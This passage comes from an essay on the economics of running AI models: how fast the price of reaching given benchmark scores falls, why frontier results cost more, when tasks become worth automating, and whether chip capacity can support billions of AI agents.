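Burtsev's condition also doesn't specify how many copies have to run. In the earlier example, Colossus 2 has headroom of 1,500 for one user and 0.0015 for a million, so the same system could meet the condition or fall far short of it.

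### What the same result costs a year later

AI companies charge by the token, but newer models often use more tokens to answer the same question. Gundlach and colleagues therefore calculated the cost of running each model on a whole benchmark, using the lowest token prices on offer between April 2024 and November 2025. After leaving out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, they estimated that the cost of achieving a given score fell roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

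To separate the effects of hardware, algorithms and competition on price, the paper looks at open-weight models, which anyone can download and sell access to. Sellers of the same model compete on price, so a fall in its price should mostly reflect better technology. Dividing that fall by the improvement in hardware gives the contribution of algorithms. The extra fall in the market as a whole roughly measures competition. Multiplying the three factors gives the total fall in price. The table applies this method to the paper's results for GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, and for practice papers from a mathematics contest.

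| Cause of the yearly fall in price | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| More competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Total | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

The competition figures assume that open and closed models improve technically at the same pace, which may not be true. The totals are also uncertain. For science, the 90 percent confidence interval is 2.4- to 11.5-fold. For software engineering, Gundlach and colleagues had only 13 data points, too few to rule out a rise in price.

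In *The plunging price of thought*, an Epoch AI report written with Luke Emberson, Roodman (2026) found that the price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Tabarrok (2026) cites one of the report's examples in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. Scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question with o3 in January 2025, and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

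Prices fall fastest for new AI abilities. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a score can briefly charge a premium before competitors force the price down. A reader of their article objects that part of the fall comes from investors covering AI companies' losses. If so, some of it could reverse when the companies have to make a profit.

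These studies follow the cheapest model at each level, but many buyers don't switch to it. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. A buyer who stayed with the same model in 2025 and 2026 saved only about 10 percent a year, while quality-adjusted prices fell by about half each year. Zhu found no clear fall in the price per completed task, because reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, used more tokens as each token got cheaper.

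Zhu also tested how much the result depends on benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data. Removing these benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of the models but changed the yearly price fall by a factor of 1.6. A benchmark can apparently be good enough for choosing a model but not for building a price index.

These rates lead to vastly different costs after a decade. If costs fell fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a $1 billion workload would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. If they halved each year, it would cost almost $1 million. If they fell 13-fold a year, the recent rate, it would cost less than a cent, which is a good reason to doubt that this rate can last that long.

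### The rising cost of the best results

All these prices are for results that some AI system has already achieved. Gundlach and colleagues found that, over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This can happen even while existing results get cheaper. If a given amount of computation becomes 10 times cheaper but the next small improvement in the score takes 100 times as much computation, the best result costs 10 times as much as before.

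Some of the apparent progress in AI comes from spending more on each answer. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost fixed, scores on the science benchmark improved only about half as fast. Holding the cost fixed made much less difference in mathematics and coding, possibly because better training helped more in those subjects.

Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) raises the same concern about AI agents. It divides the cost of running an agent on a task by the hours a person would need for it, which gives an hourly rate to compare with a human wage. In METR's chart of cost against task length, a human software engineer costs about $120 an hour whatever the task's length, while an agent's hourly rate rises steeply as tasks approach the longest it can manage. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks.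 The rate for o3 rose from $40 an hour at its lowest to $350 for tasks of an hour and a half, half of which o3 failed.

Ord concludes that the length of tasks AI can complete is growing partly because of unsustainable spending, and that practical uses will fall further behind it. Ord calls the evidence moderate. The chart covers few models, and METR seems to have estimated some of OpenAI's prices from those of an older model. The chart shows that longer tasks cost more per hour, but Ord didn't plot hourly cost against release dates, so the claim that hourly cost rises over time is weaker.

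Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to a related essay by Ord on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Ord argued that this training helps mainly by teaching models to use longer chains of reasoning. A developer pays for training once, but the longer reasoning costs money every time the model runs. Ord also estimated that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much computation when the model runs.

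Epoch AI accepts that longer reasoning accounts for much of the gain, but it doubts the 10,000-fold estimate, which Ord read from a few points on charts with no numbers on one axis. Its main reply is that the burden doesn't last, because developers can train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones and teach models to reason more concisely. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost fell by about two-thirds.

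Epoch AI itself points out a weakness in this reply. Small models trained by imitation tend to do better on benchmarks than in real work, so the price of useful work may be falling more slowly than the price of reaching a given benchmark score. There may also be a minimum size below which a model can't be a good general agent.

Ord and Epoch AI could both be right, since Ord's argument is about the newest abilities and Epoch AI's is about abilities that already exist. Suppose each year's new abilities cost three times as much, relative to human labour, as the previous year's, and each ability then gets ten times cheaper every year. Each year's new abilities would take about half a year longer to become worth paying for than the previous year's. Affordable AI would advance at about two-thirds of the pace of the best AI, or about two-fifths if prices only halved each year.

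### When a task becomes worth automating

Epoch AI illustrates its reply with an AI system that can replicate the web interface of a complex economic model, but only for $50,000. If a person would do the job for $500, the price has to fall 100-fold before automation pays. The wait is

years = log(first cost ÷ value of the task) ÷ log(yearly fall in price)

| Yearly fall in price | Years until a $50,000 job costs $500 |
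|---|---|
| 13-fold | 1.8 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 |
| 5-fold | 2.9 |
| 4-fold | 3.3 |
| 2-fold | 6.6 |
| None | Never |

A tenfold fall is at the top of the range that Epoch AI considers likely, and a twofold fall is close to Zhu's estimate for the whole market. The date is two years away at the tenfold rate and nearly seven years away at the twofold rate. A task worth more than $50,000 would be worth automating immediately at either rate.

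If the system succeeds half the time and a failed attempt costs only the computation, each success costs twice as much as it would if every attempt succeeded. That lengthens the wait by about four months if costs fall tenfold each year, or by a year if they halve each year.

The cost of checking the work can matter more. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article points out that the price of a benchmark answer excludes retries, checks and human approval. Suppose a job costs $500 by hand. If approval costs $100, the AI has to do the job for $400, which hardly changes the date when automation becomes cheaper. If approval costs $450, the AI has to do it for $50, so its price has to fall 1,000-fold, which takes three years at the faster rate and ten at the slower one. If checking costs as much as doing the job by hand, automation never saves money, however cheap the model becomes.

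In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, enough to pay for 20 hours of the human engineer in METR's chart. OpenAI's real cost is probably lower, because it runs its own models and doesn't charge itself a profit margin. The figure also covers everything a researcher does in a day, so it isn't the price of a single task. Still, it shows that usage far beyond an ordinary subscriber's budget can make sense for people whose work is valuable enough.

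### Enough chips for everyone

Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 a year. A company could provide that much AI to a thousand researchers for $600 million a year. For a million people, it would cost $600 billion, more than eight times the combined annual revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by the first half of 2026. For 100 million people, it would cost $60 trillion, about half the world's economic output.

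Cheaper models would lower the bill, but they would also attract more users. If demand outgrows total capacity, the shortage raises the buyer's cost per task.

Epoch AI found that the amount of agent work the world's chips could do grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. In October 2026, it said the build-out could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents in the near future if they run on cheap models.

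That proviso matters a great deal, because if the most capable system needed 100 times as much computation per agent as a cheap model, the same chips could run only about 20 million copies. With capacity for agent work growing 4.6-fold a year, it would take three years to get back to 2 billion. Genewein and colleagues warn that a large share of useful work might require the more demanding models, especially in cyber-defence, where attackers and defenders both have reason to use as much AI as they can.

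A developer short of chips would probably keep its most capable system for its own researchers and the customers with the most valuable tasks, and sell a smaller one to everyone else.
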